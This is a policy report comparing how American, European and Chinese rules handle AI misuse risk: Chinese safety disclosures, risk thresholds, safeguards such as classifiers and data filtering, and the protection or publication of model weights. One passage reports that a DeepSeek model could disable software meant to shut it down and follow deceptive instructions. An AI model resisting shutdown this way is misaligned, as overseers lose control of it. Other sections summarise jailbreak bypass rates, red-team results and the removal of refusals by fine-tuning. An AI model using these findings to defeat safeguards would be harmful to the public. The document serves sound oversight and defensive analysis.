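The yellow line goes back to *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), whose title refers to the idea that safety should improve in step with capability, as on a 45-degree line. The paper presents it as an addition to company policies such as Anthropic's. Models below the yellow line would need only basic testing, and more advanced ones would need stricter assurance. According to the paper, drawing the lines requires a scientific consensus on the risks, and researchers are still far from one on weapons uplift.

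All the models the laboratory tested were in the green or yellow zones, and none crossed the yellow line for cyber offence. For biological and chemical risks, the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models were in the yellow zone, and said that stronger claims would need more detailed threat modelling. Anthropic had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 4, except that it was deciding about its own product.

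The framework's main weakness as a substitute for company thresholds is that neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba has to suspend anything if Shanghai AI Laboratory places one of its models in the red zone. The yellow zone, which calls for controlled deployment, is also hard to apply to open-weight models. AI Frontiers calls the work a significant step forward and notes that the laboratory used evaluation software from Britain's AI Security Institute, but it considers Chinese work in this field far less mature than American and British work.

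The lines could reach official guidance through TC260. In March 2026 the committee set up a working group on AI safety under Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, with CAICT's Wei Kai among the vice-chairs. At its first meeting Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance", according to Concordia AI. But the priorities TC260 published in April were grading applications, companies' security maturity, humanlike chatbots, agents, guardrails and data protection, and did not include a standard on dangerous capabilities.

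### Tracking the risk after July 2025

The Shanghai results describe models that developers have since replaced. Concordia AI now runs a monitoring platform that gives models a risk index in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. An early summary, *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring*, reported that the highest index recorded to date rose over one year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biological risks and 17% for chemical risks.

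These are cumulative maximums, which can only rise or stay level. A rise means that one model was riskier than all earlier ones, and most new models could still be safer. OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen had early spikes followed by declines. Since GPT and Claude were capable models, safeguards evidently lower a model's score on the index, while capability raises it.

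In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving. But in August it announced that the updated platform showed risk indices several times higher, with multiple models past a key threshold. The finding of "no red lines crossed" is about mid-2025 and should not reassure anyone about today's models.

Concordia AI helped write the Shanghai framework, runs the monitor and publishes much of the English-language news on the subject, so agreement among these sources is weaker evidence than agreement among independent sources.

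### What the developers publish

SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, made the broadest count of Chinese developers' safety disclosures. It reviewed 857 models that Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters story, reports the results.

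| Disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safety results for the specific model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, results available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure found | 813 | 94.9% |

The other 13 releases presumably came with some safety information but no results for that particular model. Someone choosing a model on its launch day would have had test results for about one release in 95. The share with results on weapons or cyber misuse is at most 3.6% and probably lower, because a safety evaluation may cover only offensive content or bias.

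The percentage still understates the companies' disclosure more than a reader might assume. The period starts in 2021, when hardly any developer tested for misuse. The percentage also counts minor variants the same as flagship models, so a company that published a thorough report on its best model and nothing on 19 small ones would score 5%. The reported figures include no American or European companies, so they can't show by themselves that Chinese developers disclose less than those companies do.

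In August 2026 Z.ai announced that its GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks of testing, with access limited to selected security partners. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, it trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested. Z.ai later released the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

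This is the clearest public example of a Chinese developer changing a release because of misuse risk, and the delay had some commercial cost. But Z.ai had trained the model to find vulnerabilities, and a high hacking score also helps sell it to security customers. Neither account mentions a threshold Z.ai had set beforehand, so outsiders can't tell what test result would have lengthened the delay or stopped the release.

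Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Concordia AI reported in October that ByteDance had created a new safety department.

Regulators have also disclosed some company practices. In the results of an official campaign against AI abuses, reproduced in a 2026 digest by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree, they credit MiniMax with promptly detecting and blocking attempts to use its AI to write viruses and phishing software. The other examples are more general controls. DeepSeek looks for anomalies in training data, Zhipu built a model to review content, and Alibaba improved its keyword blocking. The MiniMax example is evidence that a company can have misuse controls without much public documentation, although the digest gives no figures on how well they work.

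None of these disclosures concerns chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders have to rely mainly on Shanghai AI Laboratory, Concordia AI and foreign government testers for information about those risks.

### Applying the same test to everyone

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provides a reasonable checklist. The policies it compares include dangerous-capability thresholds, evaluations that try to bring out a model's full abilities, a schedule for those evaluations, conditions for halting development or deployment, and some form of accountability. The checklist comes from the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it favours companies that write such documents. A Chinese developer could in principle manage misuse well without such a policy, but an auditor would need other evidence.

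The alliance's commitments would meet the checklist only in part. They include testing before releases and updates and mention stakeholder oversight, but they contain no dangerous-capability thresholds or conditions for halting. The Shanghai framework has both, but no commercial developer appears to have publicly adopted it.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives each criterion a weight and supports each score with quotations from the company's text. For example, open-ended red-teaming to find unknown risks counts for 20% of its parent category. Within that criterion, the company's own testing counts for 70% and testing by outsiders for 30%. A framework that fully committed to internal testing alone would score 70% on the criterion and add 14 percentage points to the category. If the assessors find no relevant passage, the score is zero, even if the company does the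 testing.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index relies on expert judgement. For the summer 2026 edition, seven independent experts graded nine companies in six areas, and Anthropic came first in five of them (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Graders can consider a wider range of evidence than a text-based score reflects, but two graders may weigh the same evidence differently.

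Companies' results on these indexes don't divide neatly by country. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) found that Z.ai and xAI had begun to share more about how they assess risk, joining Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Reviewers also criticised Western companies, saying that Meta's trigger for adding safeguards was too high and that xAI did not explain what would happen if a model crossed one of its thresholds. They found that external reviews were "far from independent" across the industry.

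The fairest comparison is therefore between individual companies. The three leading American developers have published thresholds that outsiders can criticise and that California can enforce. Meta and xAI have published weaker ones. Z.ai has released cyber results and some information about its process. Most other Chinese developers have published little on catastrophic misuse that an auditor can assess, so a low score mostly reflects missing documents.

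### Hidden practice or unchecked promises

The Chinese pledges may guide work that outsiders can't see. Singer points out that the ministry's backing gives them weight, and that earlier alliance pledges from 2019 and 2020 fed into binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Companies that expect the new pledges to do the same have a reason to prepare early. They may also run tests without publishing them, and NIST considers it sensible to withhold some detailed risk estimates.

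Test results offer some support for this. The risk indices of several Chinese model families fell after their early peaks. In October 2026 a Chinese safety group found that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The model could still disable software meant to shut it down and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks. These companies are evidently working on safety, but pressure from customers, regulators or foreign critics could have produced the same improvement without the pledges.

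The pledges can also be read as declarations without checks. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, cautioned against Singer's talk of consensus, arguing that the Party's goals constrain what companies can do and that the state has a different idea of AI safety. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation, while the authorities focus mainly on information security and political content. If companies do what regulators check, and regulators check content, misuse for weapons will get little attention. However, the authorities' focus may be widening. In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from AI in biology.

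Several people told Asia Society that American restrictions on computing power leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. That is a plausible excuse for running fewer evaluations but a poor one for having no thresholds, since a company doesn't need computing power to write down which test results would make it delay a release.

CAICT could settle some of the disagreement, because it tests models and has close ties to the companies. In February 2026 it added frontier safety to its benchmark, including misuse in dangerous domains. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes its invitation to companies to register for assessments. But CAICT has published its results without naming the models, so a good score can't support any particular company's claim to have kept its promises. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 also covered only some of the new risks,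 according to Concordia AI.

The first reading is probably right about cyber misuse at a few companies, where the GLM-5.3 delay, MiniMax's blocking and Moonshot's data filtering are evidence of real work. The second reading fits chemical and biological weapons better. It also fits the text of the alliance's commitments better, because a company could keep all of them without testing for chemical or biological misuse. An auditor should give a company, Chinese or American, no credit for misuse testing it won't show, but shouldn't treat silence as proof that the company does none. A Chinese developer that wanted to settle the matter could adopt the Shanghai lines as its own, state which zone each new model is in, and let an outside tester publish the result with the model named.

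## Choosing safeguards

Once a developer has decided how much risk it will accept, it needs safeguards that keep its model within that limit. Officials can name a specific measure and expect the developer to carry it out as written (a prescribed safeguard), or they can state a result and let the developer choose how to achieve it (an outcome-based safeguard). Fire regulations, for example, might require a sprinkler in every room or require that everybody can get out within three minutes.

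### A menu, a result and a named measure

Appendix B of NIST's AI 800-1 lists example measures in six groups: better training, detecting and blocking misuse, limiting access, releasing in stages, working with other organisations, and halting development if nothing else is enough. NIST warns that their effectiveness "can vary widely", so it advises developers to get evidence that a safeguard works before relying on it, for example from a red team or from the safeguard's record on a similar model.

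Measure 5.1 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires signatories to use safeguards that are appropriate for the way they release the model and "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The measure gives eight examples, but a signatory could comply without using any of them. Signatories must describe every safeguard to the AI Office, explain how it meets the measure, and state its limitations. The Code doesn't specify how much robustness is sufficient.

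In China, TC260 specifies which safeguards developers should use. In its framework, it tells them to keep weapons data out of training, and the standard used for filing adds a list of blocked keywords and a test of refusals.

| Safeguard | AI 800-1 | Code of Practice | Chinese guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Example | Example, aimed at a model's bad habits | Named, for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles |
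| Refusal training | Example | Example | Filing test with a pass mark |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Example | Example | Keyword list needed for filing |
| Monitoring | A separate objective | Required after release, by methods the signatory chooses | Legal duty to act against users who break the law |
| Vetted access | Example | Example | Limits by type of use, not by user |

GovAI sorts current industry practice in much the same way. It counts data filtering and later training as safeguards within the model, and monitoring and access control as safeguards around it.

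### Filtering the training data

Developers usually filter training data in stages. Before training, a fast program flags documents that contain suspicious terms, a slower classifier checks the flagged ones, and the developer deletes those that fail. This reduces the dangerous knowledge an attacker can draw out of the model. But a developer that finds a gap in its filter after training can't fix it without training again.

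In versions 1.0 and 2.0 of its framework, TC260 tells developers to exclude from training "sensitive data" from high-risk fields, such as data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. In its client briefing *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), the law firm DLA Piper says such data "must not be used". That is a fair reading of the clause, but the framework is not binding, as Sheehan and Singer point out. According to Xinhua, TC260 adjusted its technical measures for version 3.0, so developers should cite the new edition's wording rather than assume that the clause carried over.

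The clause doesn't define "sensitive data". The term could mean only weapons manuals, which make up a tiny part of any training set, or it could include much of virology and toxicology. Excluding all of that would make the model worse at medicine. The clause also gives no test for whether the exclusion worked, so a developer could claim to have complied after deleting any number of documents.

Chinese standards on training data focus on problems other than chemical, biological and cyber misuse. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has translated a draft national standard, *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, in which "safety" includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule. China finalised the standard in April 2025, but CSET had found no public copy of the final text when it published the translation. In its basic safety requirements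 for generative AI services, TC260 tells developers to reject a data source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. That rule would exclude a website full of banned material but not a single dangerous paper in a respectable journal. TC260 also wants developers to add more foreign-language text, so a weapons filter has to work in every language they collect.

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Anthropic, 2025) compared models trained with and without material on CBRN weapons, using a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge. Filtering out the material lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing scores 25%, so the margin above guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8, which Anthropic correctly describes as a 33% reduction relative to guessing. But the unfiltered model was only a little better than guessing, so the result is only weak evidence of how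 filtering would affect a strong model. Anthropic found no loss of useful abilities.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models knew much less about the subject but did as well as the others on unrelated tasks. They were also far more resistant to later attempts to teach them the missing material than models that relied on safeguards added after training. However, they could still use dangerous information supplied in the conversation or found by a search tool.

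Filtering also takes little computing power, less than 1% of what training needed in *Deep Ignorance*. It is unclear whether the paper's results hold for frontier models, which are far larger and might infer some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science. Filtering is harder to apply to cyber misuse, since code that attacks a system and code that tests its defences can be identical. Moonshot, a large developer, nevertheless filtered cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

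### Teaching the model to refuse

In refusal training, a developer shows a finished model many dangerous requests, each paired with a suitable refusal, and rewards it for responding in the same way. This makes the model less likely to share dangerous knowledge but doesn't remove that knowledge. NIST calls safeguards of this kind "often underdeveloped and brittle".

Developers differ greatly in how well their models refuse malicious requests. In September 2025, CAISI sent several models openly malicious requests, using a common, publicly known trick for getting past refusals. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of them, while the American reference models complied with 8%. Even a good result on such a test can mislead, as CAISI's later work on GLM-5.2 showed.

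A safeguard that stops most single attempts can still fail against repeated ones. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half of the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time. A developer that tested each attack once would then report that its safeguards held about 93% of the time, but an attacker with 40 attempts would succeed about 94% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failures and some models always resist a particular approach, but testing each attack only once will usually overstate how well a safeguard works.

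Refusal training takes little computing power. Its main drawback is that models may refuse honest users whose questions resemble dangerous ones, such as a pharmacist asking about overdoses. China's filing test limits unnecessary refusals, but the limit applies to cultural and historical subjects. In a recital, the European code recognises methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", and acknowledges that such precision takes more work.

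### Filters on questions and answers

A company can also use a second, smaller model as a classifier that checks the user's messages and the main model's output, and stops the exchange if it looks dangerous. The company can retrain this classifier in days, even though it can't change the main model's training data once training is over.

Chinese guidance starts with keyword filtering. TC260's basic safety requirements set a minimum of 10,000 blocked terms and call for updates at least once a week. The list must cover political and social risks in detail, but it doesn't have to cover weapons. Keyword lists are also unsuited to much of the problem, because a beginner can ask for help growing cells without using a suspicious word. In the trial with 153 novices, that was the task on which models gave the clearest help.

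The best public evidence on classifiers comes from Anthropic, which tested its own product. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues trained classifiers on examples of permitted and forbidden exchanges that a language model wrote from a list of rules. They then ran 10,000 machine-written attacks against a version of Claude, and the classifiers reduced the share that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%.

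The safeguard used 23.7% more computing power and raised the share of ordinary requests refused by 0.38 percentage points, an increase too small to be statistically significant. On a service with a million requests a day, that would still mean 3,800 extra refusals, many of them presumably to students and scientists.

In February 2025, Anthropic then invited the public to try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a demonstration version protected by the classifiers. Some 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Four got answers to all eight questions, and one found a single approach that worked on every question. The classifiers stopped nearly everyone, which is valuable if the worry is a lone amateur, but they were not enough against the most skilled few.

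Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, describes a system in which a light check screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that uses more compute. The system used a fortieth of the compute of a simpler design and refused 500 of a million ordinary requests (0.05%). In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody got it to answer all the target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

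These experiments mostly concern chemical and biological weapons, where a company can describe the forbidden subject fairly well. There is much less public evidence about safeguards against cyber misuse. A security engineer and a criminal may send the same request, so a classifier that sees only the request can't tell them apart.

One useful measure of a safeguard's robustness is how long experts need to find a general way past it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute compared safeguards against biological misuse on two models released six months apart. The time the institute's experts needed rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. But the institute has broken through the safeguards of every system it has tested.

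### Monitoring accounts

Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations over weeks, whereas a classifier checks a single exchange. NIST suggests monitoring in tiers, with inexpensive automated scans first and people reviewing what the scans find, partly to protect users' privacy. A company can then warn a user, close the account or strengthen its other safeguards.

Under TC260's basic requirements, a provider should take measures such as suspending service to a user who enters illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day. An auditor can verify compliance in minutes, but the rule does not cover users whose questions each look harmless on their own.

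Evidence that monitoring works comes mainly from the companies that do it. *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, a commentary from NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, discusses a report that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic described several cases in which researchers tried to use its models for biology with both beneficial and harmful uses, and said it had disrupted the activity each time. NTI finds this encouraging. The cases show that monitoring catches some people, but not what share, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed.

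The main burden is human review. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of a million users are planning serious misuse, and that a detector flags 95% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 19 real cases and 1,000 innocent people, so reviewers would find roughly one real case in every 54 files. In biology, reviewers would also need enough expertise to tell a vaccine project from weapons work, a distinction Anthropic calls difficult to make.

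### Vetted access

When the same request could be innocent or criminal, a company can use vetted access, which requires users to prove their identity and their reasons before they get the most dangerous features. NIST suggests limiting high-risk versions of a model to users with a lower risk of misuse. It also suggests giving vetted researchers a version with fewer safeguards so that they can test it. The European code lists access for vetted users, widened step by step, as one way to stage a release.

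Developers have limited access to selected users mostly for cyber capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. OpenAI set up a trusted-access programme for security professionals the same year, and Z.ai delayed its release of GLM-5.3 and gave selected partners early access.

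None of this evidence is experimental. There is no obvious way to count the attacks that vetting prevented, and the developers haven't published how many applicants they turned away or how many approved users later caused trouble. The drawbacks are easier to see. A small hospital's IT team needs the defensive tools as much as a large bank does, but is less likely to be approved. An attacker who steals an approved user's login gets the same access as that user.

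Chinese guidance has no close equivalent. In version 1.0 of its framework, TC260 told providers to set limits according to how people use a system and not to offer services "beyond the preset scope". This makes sense for a customer-service bot but is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, which is meant for almost any use.

### How each kind of rule fails

Most developers combine these measures, an approach the *International AI Safety Report* calls defence-in-depth. If three safeguards each stopped 90% of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 1,000 would get through. If the same attempts defeated all three, one in ten would get through. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, reports in its *Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) that some developers have begun to estimate the risk that remains with all their safeguards in place. This is the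 right quantity to estimate, and a menu or checklist of safeguards does not measure it.

Almost anyone can check a prescribed safeguard. An inspector doesn't need to know chemistry to count 10,000 keywords or look up the date of the last update. But a company can implement every prescribed safeguard and still have a dangerous model. For example, it might delete every training document that names a particular weapon, record the deletion, and never find out that the model can still answer questions about that weapon from what it learned in textbooks.

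An auditor would notice an untested safeguard from its paperwork, which would list documents removed, terms added and staff trained but include no measurements of the model. The auditor can then ask for a dangerous-knowledge test on two small models, one trained with the filter and one without. If the scores are the same, the filter did nothing useful. For a keyword list, the auditor need only read it and count the terms related to weapons or malicious software.

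Outcome-based requirements, such as "sufficiently robust" safeguards, are hard to verify. They are the right thing to ask for, since the public cares whether attackers succeed and not how the company stops them. But the company makes the first judgement about its own product, and NIST concedes that few techniques exist for testing whether safeguards are adequate in real conditions.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. GovAI's *Comments on NIST AI 800 1* urged NIST to recommend safety cases for the most capable models. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers are already exploring similar documents. A safety case makes the reasoning easier to challenge, but reviewers must still be able to find flaws in it, and the EU AI Office's evaluation unit is small.

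An auditor without a laboratory can still look for several warning signs:

- The company reports that its safeguards held, but not how many hours people spent attacking them.
- The tests were on an earlier version of the model or of the classifier.
- The section on limitations, which signatories must write, is short or general.
- The red team found nothing at all. Since the British institute has got past every system it tested, a clean result more likely means a weak test.

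Red-team hours matter because an auditor can compare them with the effort of the ten-person outside team that the Code's security measures are meant to stop. That team would put in around 4,800 hours over three months. A company whose red team spent 40 hours on the biological safeguards has tested them against a much weaker opponent than the one it expects to attack its servers, and should have to explain why.

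For security, the Code combines the two designs. It lists specific protections, and a signatory that leaves one out must replace it with something that achieves the same objective. The Code doesn't do this for misuse, probably because the field was too young in 2025 for a list that anyone would trust. The evidence on classifiers is now good enough to reconsider. A future version could make classifiers and account monitoring the default for models above a certain biological capability, and still let a company replace them if it showed that its alternative held up as well, measured in hours of attack. Inspectors could then start by checking whether the defaults were in place, and would have to judge equivalence only for companies that used an alternative.

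### What the company would put in place

For its app and API, the hypothetical company could cover the common ground with four measures:

- filtering weapons material out of the training data, with a written definition of what it removed and a test of the effect;
- refusal training, tested on harmful and harmless questions;
- filters on inputs and outputs that combine a keyword list with classifiers;
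- monitoring of accounts, with people who can review what it finds and close accounts.

Other work would be needed for only one of the three. For the EU, the company would have to show the AI Office how well its safeguards withstand attack, describe their limits, and compare the model's risk with safeguards in place to its risk when its capabilities are fully elicited. NIST also asks for evidence, but no agency collects it. For China, the company would need a keyword list of the required size, weekly updates and the prescribed refusal tests. It would also have to filter weapons data even if its classifiers made filtering unnecessary, at least to follow versions 1.0 and 2.0 of TC260's framework as written.

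AI 800-1 is a voluntary draft, so it adds no requirements. Its most distinctive suggestion is to work with people outside the AI industry, for instance on screening synthetic DNA orders. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) likewise treats societal measures as a complement to technical ones.

The European requirements take the most work, so it would be sensible to design for them first and add the Chinese items afterwards. A company that started with the Chinese items would have a keyword list and a pass mark, but no evidence about attackers to show the AI Office.

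The company also has to decide which measures apply everywhere. It can run the Chinese keyword list only in China and offer vetted access only where it can check identities. Because it has only one model, any training data it filters out to follow TC260's non-binding framework will also be missing for customers in Europe and America. This hardly matters for weapons manuals, but if the company read "sensitive data" broadly, a European vaccine laboratory would be using a weaker model.

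## Protecting model weights, or publishing them

Most of a developer's safeguards for its app and API run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a copy of the weights running elsewhere, whether that copy was stolen or downloaded after publication. NIST also warns that once weights are widely available, a developer's options for withdrawing the model or preventing people from sharing and modifying it are "severely limited".

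The company therefore has to decide how closely to guard the file, and whether to give it away.

### Guarding the file

Objective 3 of NIST's AI 800-1 is to protect the model from unauthorised access "if necessary", which the company judges from its threat profiles. If theft would add to the misuse risk, NIST suggests estimating how likely theft is, including by employees. One way to do this is to hire testers who try to break in. NIST also suggests protections such as limiting large data transfers out of the company's systems and requiring two people to act together to access the weights. It gives similar advice to cloud providers that store weights for developers.

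The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* requires each signatory to set a Security Goal specifying which attackers its protections should stop. The goal must cover both insiders and the ten-person outside team that the Code describes. The Code's definition of insiders includes disgruntled employees, industrial spies and AI models that copy themselves out of the company's systems.

Signatories must also plan for "other expected threat actors", taking into account their models' current and expected capabilities. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, but a developer whose model is good at breaking into networks should expect their interest. An auditor should ask such a developer to explain a Security Goal that covers no threat beyond the ten-person team.

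Appendix 4 of the Code lists the protections in detail. Among other things, a signatory should:

- keep a register of every device and location where it stores the weights;
- encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only in temporary memory;
- check at least every six months which people and programs may reach them;
- run background checks on anyone who might get access;
- have teams attempt break-ins, and bring in outside reviewers if its own staff lack the expertise.

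A company that plans to publish its weights must still guard them until it does. This makes sense because a leak during training would make the model available before anyone had assessed it.

Chinese guidance on protecting weights is much less detailed. TC260's first framework lists the theft of algorithms among the dangers to AI systems, the industry alliance's members promise to secure their infrastructure, and the Cybersecurity Law places general duties on anyone who runs a network. None of them lists protections for weights. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they protect their weights, but it sets no minimum standard.

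### How the European exemption can widen

The Code exempts a model from the whole security commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. The reasoning is that nobody gains much by stealing a model when a better one is free. But the exemption can extend to more models whenever any developer publishes a stronger one, even a developer that never signed the Code.

CAISI's figures show how quickly this can happen. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the most cyber-capable open-weight model in June 2026, scored 24% on ExploitBench, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 then scored 32%. Suppose the company's closed model scores 28% and Kimi K3 is also better at everything else. The company would have had to guard its weights while GLM-5.2 led, but could have stopped the day Moonshot published Kimi K3, even though its own model was no less dangerous.

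CAISI has estimated that leading Chinese open-weight models are about four to eight months behind the American frontier. If the gap stays that size, the Code would require developers to protect a closed frontier model's weights for less than a year.

The Code specifies that the comparison is between single versions of each model, but not which abilities count in deciding whether one is "inferior". A model could be weaker than the best open one in coding but stronger in biology. Signatories have agreed to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, which is to reduce systemic risk. On that basis, the company should claim the exemption only if one open model is stronger in every dangerous ability its own model has.

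Even on this strict reading, the exemption goes too far. Appendix 4 includes checks for tampering with training data, which customers need whether or not a better model is freely available. A single reckless publication would also release every signatory with a weaker model from the commitment. Article 55 of the AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity and contains no such exemption, so the Commission could still object to poor security, though a signatory would reply that it had followed the Code. The AI Office could reduce the problem by asking signatories to compare models separately for each risk and by keeping the tampering checks for everyone.

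### Which safeguards survive publication

| Safeguard | What happens to it after publication |
|---|---|
| Filters on questions and answers | Anyone who runs the model can leave them out |
| Account monitoring and vetted access | They work only on the developer's own service |
| Refusal training | It stays in the weights, but further training can weaken it |
| Filtered training data | The knowledge stays missing until somebody supplies it |

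Refusal training is fragile in an open model because the dangerous knowledge remains in the weights. Developers often fine-tune a finished model, training it further on a small set of examples to suit a particular job. According to NIST, users can make a model refuse dangerous requests less often by fine-tuning it through an API. People who hold the weights have even more freedom, since no company can inspect the examples they use.

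Some safeguards do little even before anyone modifies the model. When American and British government testers examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights, the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop attacks, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

Protection from filtering dangerous material out of the training data lasts longer than safeguards added after training, at least in biology, as O'Brien, Casper and colleagues showed with small models. It may not last as well for hacking, because the material an attacker would use to retrain the model looks much like ordinary security training material.

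NIST also lists training methods meant to make safeguards harder to remove, and "unlearning", which is meant to remove specific knowledge from a trained model. For an open model, only a red team that has the weights and may retrain them can provide evidence that such measures work. Under the Code, a signatory's safeguards should withstand fine-tuning attacks, among other pressures.

### What the rules require before publication

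The AI Act treats open-source models more lightly, but not those with systemic risk, so a company that develops such a model has the same Article 55 duties whether it sells access or gives the weights away. Under the Code of Practice, the company's safety margin must allow for people disabling the model's safeguards, and one of the example measures is not making the weights available for download at first.

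These provisions set a strict test for publication, if a signatory applies them honestly. The signatory can't count on filters or account monitoring to keep the risk of a published model within its limits. If the risk becomes unacceptable, the Code's remedy is to withdraw or recall the model, but that would remove only the official download.

Under NIST's guidance, a company assesses the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights by comparing the model with existing open ones and considering how publication would change the number of people with access and what they could do. NIST suggests offering the model through an API first, or to a small audience, and learning from how people use it before releasing the weights. This can reveal some misuse, but it reveals little about what people could do after retraining the model, because they can't retrain it freely until they have the weights.

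The marginal-risk test has the same weakness as the Code's exemption, because each published model raises the baseline for the next.

The only remedy in China's Framework 2.0 for malicious models built on open ones was to assess inherited security flaws. In October 2026, another part of the Chinese government proposed export controls that would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find software flaws, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It is unclear whether a general-purpose model that can find flaws would count as such a tool, or whether posting its weights on a foreign site would count as an export. If both did, the controls could restrict Chinese developers' open releases more than anything TC260 has written.

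### American policy on open models

The US government may have changed course on open models within a few months. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that allows the government access to certain models in the 30 days before their release. On 4 August the White House showed leading companies a framework for testing models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American media reports, says that the framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyber capabilities, and that companies submit them voluntarily. American open-weight models were exempt, though the government might review one later if its abilities increased sharply. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) reports the same exemption.

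Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back* (2026) reported that officials were preparing to include powerful open-weight models after all. Outsiders can't check this, because the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026). In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, which suggests that companies may not feel free to refuse.

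An exemption for open models excuses the models for which testing before release is most urgent. If a test finds a problem in a closed model after release, the developer can add a filter the same day, but testing before publication is the last chance to act on a problem in an open one. The government may have had other reasons for the exemption, such as not slowing American open models while Chinese ones spread. But open-weight AI doesn't appear to be a formal priority. Stan (2026) points out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left it off a list of 15 technologies critical to national security.

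The government could also act after publication. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work once developers have lost control of the weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Computing power is an obvious candidate, since a very large model is useless to someone who can't run it.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

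Moonshot AI provides the best public example of a developer changing a model because it intended to publish the weights. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026, with immediate access through the company's apps and API, and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed the model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as the company scaled up the later stages of training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. For the open release, it removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

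Moonshot then measured the effect with an in-house test of whether a model can turn recently disclosed flaws in widely used software into working attacks, giving each model three attempts per task. Constantin (2026) reports the scores in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
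| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |

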